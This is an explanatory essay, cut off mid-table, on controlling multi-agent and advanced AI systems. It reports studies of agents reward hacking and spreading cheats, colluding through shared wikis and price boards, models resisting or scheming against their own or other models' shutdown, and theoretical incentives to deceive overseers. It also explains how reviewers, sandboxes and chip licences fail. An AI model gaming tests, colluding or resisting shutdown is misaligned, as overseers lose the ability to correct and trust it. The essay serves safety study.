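Even if the parts stay separate, they may together pursue an aim that none of them has. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, cite Drexler's 2019 report for this concern and try to make it precise. They treat a group as a single agent when its behaviour can be successfully predicted by assuming that it acts rationally towards a goal.

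Jørgensen and colleagues' simplest example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train AI. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. Neither is trying to maximise the real reward. But when the critic is accurate, the actor favours the actions that bring the most reward, so the pair behaves as if it were seeking reward. They show mathematically that a model with one reward-seeking agent is a faithful simplification of the model with a separate actor and critic.

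The purchasing assistant could develop something similar if the company let its parts learn. A worker might learn to draft orders that the reviewer approves, while the reviewer learned to predict which orders lead to complaints from staff. Together they would keep complaints low, but they might do so either by finding good suppliers or by favouring ones whose defects nobody notices until much later. The company would find no instruction in either part to hide defects.

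Ngo sees the danger in the overseer, the system that assigns work to the modules. Combining modules to handle a new task takes broad knowledge of the world, and carrying out a complex plan may take a long time. An overseer trained to do this could use the modules for its own goal, even if every module were narrow and short-lived. Ngo anticipates that Drexler could reply that the overseer would itself consist of limited services, and says the disagreement would then return to whether such an overseer could compete.

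Moonshot's trained coordinator resembles a small-scale version of Ngo's overseer, but it works on tasks that end, and nothing in the published description suggests a goal beyond them. There is little evidence that groups of current agents acquire lasting hidden aims. There is broader agreement that a group can behave harmfully in ways that examining its members individually would not reveal. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. Drexler's forecast is similar, but they treat the possibility as a reason for new safeguards on transactions between agents.

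Official guidance, such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, now also calls for tests of the whole system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such failures often take time to build up, so the tests have to run over many rounds in realistic conditions.

### When reviewers fail together

Parts don't need a common aim to defeat a safeguard. They may simply share a weakness. If the company had three independent reviewers and each missed 10% of faulty orders, all three would miss the same one only 0.1% of the time (0.1³ = 0.001). Now suppose that a shared flaw, perhaps a misunderstanding about foreign currencies, makes all three fail together in 5% of cases. In the other 95% they behave as before. The chance that a fault gets past all of them becomes:

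0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051

That is about 5.1%, or roughly fifty times the earlier figure. A fourth reviewer with the same flaw would barely help, because the total cannot fall below 5%. The company would do better to find a reviewer that handles currencies correctly.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real models share mistakes. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 human readers had given. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one item.

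A standard formula converts such overlap into an effective number of independent votes. It divides the number of judges, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)φ, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel got 72.0% right, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, so some of the shared errors could be due to hard questions. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges, or 13.5% when measured more finely.

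Other kinds of work show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If the trend with accuracy continues, better reviewers will also share more of their errors.

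### How cheating spreads between agents

Shared weaknesses exist before the agents begin work. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another, as *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

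Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry automatically labeled as accepted or rejected. The results below come from several experiments with this model.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
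| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid's two explanations are that agents may treat acceptance as permission, and that a cheat shows them a method that gets past the test. Rejection removes the permission, but later agents can still see the method. No one has tested whether deleting the rejected code would stop the copying.

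In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence came from the software around the model, and developers might well write something similar without thinking much about it.

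Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the recent code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried a label. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The conditions were artificial, since every task was a programming problem with a broken test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But with no change to its weights, a model that was nearly always honest alone became nearly always dishonest after seeing an accepted cheat. A company that had tested one copy and found it reliable would have learned very little about how the team would behave.

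### Different models and fewer channels

Drexler would probably reply that these teams break most of his rules against collusion, since their members were copies of one model reading one another's work. He proposes using different models and limiting what passes between them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends using models from different providers and regularly reshuffling the agents.

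Some of Vaid's results support him. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so such an agent could have broken the chain. But relying on one brand would be unwise. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Starting a new agent also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

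*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on diversity. The researchers designed their experiment after OpenAI agents had used a shared software repository to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. They gave groups of agents a quiz, and each agent had private notes with only some of the answers. The agents could post on a shared wiki, but the rules forbade sharing answers. The wiki had no search function or list of pages, so one agent could find another's answer only by guessing the page's exact title.

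Copies of one model collude well because they tend to choose the same title. Averaged over five models, agents obtained and used a forbidden answer in 17% of possible cases in groups of two and 56% in groups of 128. Tan and colleagues then mixed two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B. The probability of choosing the same title was 0.30 for two Qwen copies, 0.64 for two Gemma copies, and about 0.05 for one of each. All 11 mixed groups colluded less than the weighted average of the single-model groups.

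The benefit of diversity was modest and shrank from 15 percentage points in evenly mixed groups of four to 6 points in groups of 16. The copies of each model had formed their own community, which colluded about as much as a small group of that model would have by itself. If the wiki had listed its pages, the models would not have needed to guess titles, and much of the protection from their different guesses would have been lost.

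The evidence from markets is less encouraging. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices nearly as inflated as pairing two of the same size, although the agents took much longer to reach those prices. Giving the agents different time horizons did disrupt the collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that markets settled in 52 of 60 runs with one model and 50 of 60 with two, excluding one GPT model that kept changing its prices. These results favour Drexler's advice to give systems different objectives over simply buying them from different companies.

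Restricting communication between agents is also difficult. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by using the public board where they listed them. Sellers need to see prices to do their job, so removing the board would also end the market.

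Reviewers are easier to keep separate when they only have to judge. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), groups of agents that discussed a question became more extreme, and in 53 runs every agent that took a position ended up on the same side. A company can avoid this by having each reviewer submit a verdict before seeing the others'. Mixing models may help too. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that mixed groups produced more varied ideas than any single-model group across 20 topics. But Kohli's panel already drew on seven families of models, which is a reason not to expect too much from mixing.

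Cutting channels also stops honest agents from using them to warn others. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single unlabelled cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings did much less once the cheat had been accepted in the record, and 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning. If the purchasing company stopped its workers from reading one another's messages, a fraudulent order could no longer serve as an example, but a worker that recognised the fraud could not alert the others before the reviewer approved it.

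## The case for building systems that accept being switched off

Separate reviewers, restricted channels and spending limits all constrain an AI system from outside. Some researchers think it is unsafe to rely on such controls when a very capable system has a reason to defeat them. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thinks an extremely intelligent system would find this only slightly harder than misbehaving with no detonator in place.

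*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that developers should build a system that has no reason to resist them, rather than one that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". The second kind of system may find gaps in restrictions that looked solid to its developers. The paper compares this to a toaster that burns the bread, where engineers should not add a cooling element that fights the heating coil.

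### Why staying on helps with most goals

The usual argument that AI systems will resist being switched off is instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro set out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises the part about survival: even a robot that is indifferent between life and death has to avoid death if dying would stop it from achieving its goal. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

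The same reasoning applies to patches. If developers gave an agent the wrong goal by mistake, it would judge any correction by that goal, just as LeCun's agent would judge a new cost module by its existing one. Soares and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agent fully understands what its developers meant. The agent might therefore have reason to hide the mistake from them.

The argument that an AI system will resist being switched off depends on several conditions. The system must choose actions for their consequences, be able to predict that it could be switched off, and have some way to prevent this. More running time must also help it achieve its goal, which is why Drexler holds that bounded tasks remove the motive to resist. Finally, none of the system's other goals can outweigh the benefit of staying on.

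In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad focuses on this last condition. Bostrom argues that if something would help with many goals, many agents will pursue it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise have goals that conflict with resisting shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad adds that an argument about catastrophe needs an even stronger premise, that systems would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would lead to disaster. He points out that a disaster would also ruin many of the goals they might have.

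Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to reach the stronger conclusion mathematically. They assume that training fixes an agent's behaviour only in the situations it has met, and that in new situations every set of rewards that fits the training is equally likely. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or move to states that it can keep revisiting. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping two rewards turns any set that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing. When there are many states that the agent can keep revisiting, most of the possible agents avoid shutdown.

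Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these rewards are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour some shutdown requests may well honour new ones.

Thorstad's criticisms show that instrumental convergence does not by itself make a system likely to resist being switched off. They are less useful to a developer who cannot check which goals a system has learned, because the additional premises that would make resistance likely might be true of that system. Designing the system to accept being switched off is a way to avoid depending on whether those premises are true.

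### Paying an agent to be indifferent

For Soares and colleagues, a corrigible system does more than put up with correction. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. To study part of this problem, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and ask for a goal that would make the agent:

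- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not try to prevent the press;
- not try to cause the press;
- build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. The agent could lower this chance to 10% by deceiving them or raise it to 90% by alarming them. Either trick takes effort and reduces the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.

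| Reward for shutting down | Behave honestly | Deceive to avoid the press | Alarm people into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the agent's reward for being shut down is 2, it does best by deceiving people, and if the reward is 20, it does best by frightening them, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. It does best by being honest when the reward matches the value of normal operation, but that value keeps changing. An agent that was indifferent to shutdown at first would have a reason to avoid it if its prospects improved, for example if it won a lottery.

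Armstrong's solution is to keep adjusting the reward. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives the following if someone presses the button:

shutdown reward + (expected normal reward if nobody presses − expected shutdown reward if someone presses)

The term in brackets compensates the agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down and removes whatever it would gain. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed. It will not give up even a little of that total to change the chance of a press, and it shuts down when the button is pressed. But this indifference has two unwanted effects.

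First, the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown behaviour working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra time, and the agent will not spend it, however dangerous the runaway machines would be, because the compensation cancels any penalty for failing to stop them. Over time, the agent itself might still obey the button while more and more of the systems it had built kept running after it shut down.

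Second, the agent may arrange for its own shutdown after bad news. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent just watches, it expects (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal reward if nobody presses it becomes 10. The agent receives the same amount as compensation after tails, so it prefers to build the arm. A more capable agent might take wild gambles and force a shutdown after every loss. It might also try to change its programmers so that they would not press the button after good news.

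Armstrong's own version avoids the first problem, but his agents still act as though they had false beliefs, which can lead them to accept bad bets. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody had a solution with all five properties. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define for a system in the middle of a large project. On a building site, stopping every crane at once might endanger people nearby, but making the site safe first could require parts of the system to run for days.

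### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the system a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A person who always chooses correctly will stop the robot only when its action would be harmful. Because the robot shares the person's interests, it benefits from being stopped in those cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is better, because the person's use of the switch gives it information about what they want.

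People make mistakes, however. Suppose the office purchasing assistant is considering a large order of chairs. The order would be worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the assistant places the order without asking, its expected value is:

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to an employee who makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, good orders go through with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*:

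(0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*)) + (0.4 × −20 × *e*) = 6 − 14*e*

Deferring is therefore best as long as 6 − 14*e* is greater than 0, which means *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. The assistant should consult even a fairly unreliable employee. If *e* were higher than 3/7, the assistant would do best to switch itself off.

Now suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the order is good. Acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so deferring is better only when *e* is below about 0.095. If the employee makes the wrong decision one time in ten, the assistant now does better by bypassing the switch.

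| Probability that the order is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring | Deferring is best while the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2.0% |

Once a system thinks an action is probably good, greater confidence makes it less tolerant of human error. A system that is completely certain will defer only to a person who never makes mistakes. This is a serious problem because people most need the switch when a system is confidently wrong. Whether a system defers also depends on how often it expects people to make mistakes, and a highly capable system might come to expect many.

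A system would sometimes be right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and letting the toddler switch it off would be dangerous. An office assistant that came to treat employees the same way would be hard to correct.

Later work confirmed that the result depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the person's competence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot cannot always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns about the person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person reasons imperfectly, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

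A system with no idea what its users want would be of little use, because it could not choose which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. More uncertainty than that gives the robot a stronger reason to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

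The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the switch. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection in 2015. They imagine a system that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction and knows it does not fully understand what that is. It might study whether opiates or stimulants make people happier, while still resisting anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The system is uncertain about the details of its goal but certain about the mistaken rule it uses to fill them in.

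Thorstad is more optimistic about what shutdown requests can achieve. His dog drops something disgusting when he tells it to, although it would have preferred to eat the thing if he had said nothing. He argues that an urgent request from a person is strong evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and that a system that cares about people's preferences would take this into account. This is plausible for a system that does care, but the off-switch game builds that concern into the robot from the start, so it offers little protection against a system that has learned the wrong goal.

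### No preference about how long to run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley wants a safeguard that would work even for a system with the wrong goal. He considers it a third line of defence, for cases where developers fail both to make an agent do what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He thinks both aims are hard to achieve because they depend on complex human preferences, so he looks for something simpler to train.

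Thornley starts from theorems showing that, under ordinary assumptions about preferences, an agent will rarely be neutral about when it shuts down, because neutrality requires its options to be exactly balanced. Suppose the agent has no preference between a particular short run before shutdown and a particular long one. If the long run becomes slightly better, the agent will prefer it and may resist shutdown, while a slight improvement to the short run may lead it to seek shutdown.

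These theorems assume that preferences are complete, which roughly means that a small improvement to either option always breaks a tie. Thornley observes that ordinary preferences don't always work this way. A customer might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, yet still choose at random between pistachio and mint with chips.

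*The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, first proposed training agents to have preferences between two runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad the runs are. It calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

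Thornley argues that this does not mean the agent would resist shutdown half the time. He points out that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will shut down, so resisting only changes the odds of each possible running time. He argues that an agent with no preference between those running times would not give anything up to change the odds, just as a customer who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel would not bribe the shop to rig it.

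He illustrates this with an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The agent must give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, but resisting makes a longer run much more likely.

| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it runs longer | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

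An agent that maximised its expected total would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each running time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip for both running times, so it allows shutdown. It behaves rather like a person who is certain that they cannot affect when they will die. Such a person might still save money and plan ahead, but would not spend anything to live longer.

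The result depends on resistance making the agent do worse at its goal for each possible running time. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resistance takes time and computing power that the agent could otherwise use. Among the exceptions he discusses, an agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the best site, so people should have several ways to stop it. It might also build a machine that resists shutdown only after good news, much like the arm in the coin-toss example. Thornley expects such cases to be rare and fairly easy to detect.

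The main objection is that these agents would be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 for its user legally or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Theft makes early shutdown 99% likely, whereas legal work makes it only 1% likely. Legal work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3. But the agent compares the options separately for each possible running time, and theft earns $1 more in every case, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people could then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. This works if the damage is small enough to repair, which is hard to count on when an agent does not mind provoking its own shutdown.

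Thorstad objects that neutrality also makes agents less useful. In a simple game, an agent can collect one coin in a short run or many in a long one. A fully neutral agent chooses each length half the time, no matter how many coins the long run offers. Thornley argues that real agents would be uncertain how long they will run and could still make long-term investments. Even so, they would miss benefits that required spending resources to stay in operation.

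In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way. Each agent played the same small game repeatedly without remembering its earlier choices, and it received less reward for choosing the same run length again. It therefore did best by choosing the run length at random and collecting as many coins as possible. In unfamiliar games, the agents chose run lengths much more randomly than conventionally trained agents did. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available for the length they had chosen. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs.

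Cullen and colleagues then gave language models 100 scenarios in which they could earn more by weakening human oversight. Conventionally trained models did so 91% of the time, compared with 47% for those trained for neutrality. This is a large improvement, but 47% is close to what random choice would produce. Thornley's theory predicts that a competent agent will consistently allow shutdown when resisting has a downside. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this prediction in settings where running times are uncertain, and they plan to try larger agents and more realistic tasks.

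Researchers have also tried to combine Thornley's approach with the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to a game in which an AI learns what a person wants. One condition is that the AI's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

### Shutdown as the first goal

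In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving a system the primary goal of being shut down. Useful work would be its second goal, pursued only if it failed at the first. A weak system would be unable to reach the off switch, so it would do its work. A system with dangerous abilities would use them to switch itself off, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

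Conitzer places the system inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weaker, and anything that escapes it immediately finds a simple, reliable off switch. Every ability that worries the developers should provide a way out of the inner sandbox. For example, if they worry about the system gaining unrestricted internet access, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they could use puzzles about human psychology that are easier to solve than manipulating a real person.

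The usual problem with tripwires, which are devices that detect dangerous behaviour, is that a system trying to keep running has reason to avoid them. Conitzer's system instead has reason to set them off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) had already described this advantage.

The main objection follows from the earlier example with a shutdown reward of 20. An agent that strongly prefers shutdown but cannot reach the switch has reason to make people press it, and threatening or harming them might work. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do. Conitzer proposes making the switch easier to reach than any harmful alternative, and telling the system to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world. Developers would have to get this right for every dangerous ability, including ones they had not thought of.

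Conitzer sets out four assumptions that would make the approach safe:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers build and test a system at that weaker level before they build a dangerous one.
- The system does escape and press the switch immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous system. Conitzer calls them strong, and the last one concerns people more than machines. Developers whose system kept switching itself off might strengthen the inner sandbox until the system did some work, which would defeat the purpose. A system might also work well for years, until society depended on it, and then find a way to switch itself off at a very bad time.

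### What present models do

These proposals mostly concern systems more capable than today's, but researchers have begun to test how current models respond to shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models, several of which sometimes interfered with their own shutdown to finish a simple task. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a study in which all seven models tested sometimes acted to prevent another model's shutdown without being asked.

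The models may have resisted shutdown because they were trying to finish their tasks, in which case they should resist less when the task matters less. They may instead have learned a wish to survive, and would then resist most when shutdown is permanent. It is also possible that the instructions were unclear, in which case clearer ones should solve the problem.

There is good evidence that the task a model is given affects whether it resists shutdown. Kahn describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid shutdown. The prompts in those experiments had stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. When the researchers removed this language, the scheming almost disappeared. This is a small-scale version of what one would expect from Russell's coffee example.

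Unclear instructions also explain a good deal of the resistance to shutdown. Thorstad points out that in Schlatter and colleagues' basic test, the models were told to complete a task and had no reason to think shutdown should take priority. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of these trials. When the user's prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer version of the instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%. Ambiguity alone does not easily explain Grok 4's behaviour. It seems to have prioritised the unfinished task over a fairly plain request to allow shutdown.

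Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. A company that writes its shutdown rule only in the system prompt may therefore get less obedience than it expects.

The evidence that models wish to survive is weaker. Thorstad cites a 2025 follow-up in which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown request, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models were told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that cared about its own survival should have resisted in that case.

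The behavior in the study of models protecting one another is harder to explain. Completing the assigned task faithfully would have led to the other model's shutdown, so a drive to finish tasks would have led the models to allow it. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the task. Her team suggests that the models may have been playing a role, imitating patterns in their training data, or applying too broadly what they had learned about avoiding harm. They might also have a real motive to preserve other models. Song says the team does not know which explanation is correct.

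When models resist their own shutdown in experiments, unfinished tasks and conflicting instructions currently explain the behavior better than a general wish to survive. This is encouraging, because developers can change instructions more easily than they can remove a motive. But the experiments did not involve tasks in which continuing would cause serious harm, and the detailed results come from a few models. Even a low rate of resistance could matter at scale. If a company ran 10,000 agents and 2% ignored a shutdown request, it would have to stop 200 agents by other means.

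## The case for control through chips that need permission to run

If 200 of a company's agents ignore a shutdown request, the company can still stop the chips they run on. Some researchers think chips are the best place to keep the power to stop an AI system, because people own the chips and the system cannot run without them, whether or not it cooperates.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out the best-known version of this idea. It proposes that powerful AI chips could require an operating licence that their owners would have to renew periodically. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce export controls, the US rules on who may buy advanced chips, by making smuggled chips stop working. A regulator could use the same mechanism against a dangerous AI system by declining to renew the licences of the chips it runs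 on.

### Why start with the chips

Unlike weights, which are easy to copy, advanced chips are very hard to make. CNAS says a few allied countries contain the supply chain for the most advanced ones, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan being especially important partners for the United States. Barnett and colleagues put the number of highly advanced chip factories in the dozens. If those countries agreed on a design requirement, it would cover nearly all new cutting-edge chips.

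Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, accepts that guarding data centres is the simplest form of control. But companies also put chips where there is little oversight, and some chips are stolen or smuggled. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. Petrie therefore proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving approval, just as a dead man's switch stops a train if the driver lets go.

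Requiring a licence solves the problem of reaching the chip, but somebody still has to notice that a system is dangerous and decide to withhold approval. If software renews every licence automatically, a faulty system will keep running until a person intervenes. If an official has to approve each renewal by hand, they may come to approve them as routinely as office orders.

### How an operating licence works

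In CNAS's design, each chip contains a security module, a protected component that can block the rest of the chip. The module checks that the chip's built-in software, or firmware, is genuine and up to date, and that the chip has a valid licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version in detail:

1. A regulator keeps a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign licences. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.
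2. The regulator signs a small file for one particular chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of computing.
3. When the chip starts, it checks the signature and its own identity number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so the owner cannot use a licence twice.
4. If everything matches, the chip records the licence as used and starts work. It deducts the work it does from the allowance.
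5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days.

An idle chip uses no cycles, so an owner could save up licences for a time when the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, the regulator ask for proof that the chip has used its earlier ones. A licence with an expiry date would also prevent hoarding, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

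A chip could also slow down when its licence lapses. This would be easier on an owner who was only late to renew, but it would leave a dangerous system running.

Petrie's 2025 design is much harder to defeat. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip instead of using one security module, and each block controls some essential operation, such as directing data to the right place. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It then generates a random number and waits for a licence made for that number, so an old licence won't work. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

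These licences let a chip run any program. If the office purchasing assistant ran on a cloud company's chips, revoking the chips' licences would also stop other customers' work. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular weights or approved jobs, which would make the mechanism much more useful against a single AI system. It would also give the licence holder's regulator a say in what people compute as well as who owns a chip.

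### Location checks, slower links and joint approval

One way for officials to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The server also has to confirm that the reply came from that chip and not from another computer. A regulator could then make licence renewal depend on the result.

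Another approach limits how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together, whereas a small group can often run a finished model. Slow links could therefore hinder new training while allowing much ordinary use, but they would do little to stop a capable model that already existed.

A third proposal requires several parties to approve each licence. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests having several regulators sign, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. The number of signatures affects both security and the power to stop a chip, as this example with three regulators shows:

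| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs to forge a licence | Regulators who must refuse in order to stop a chip |
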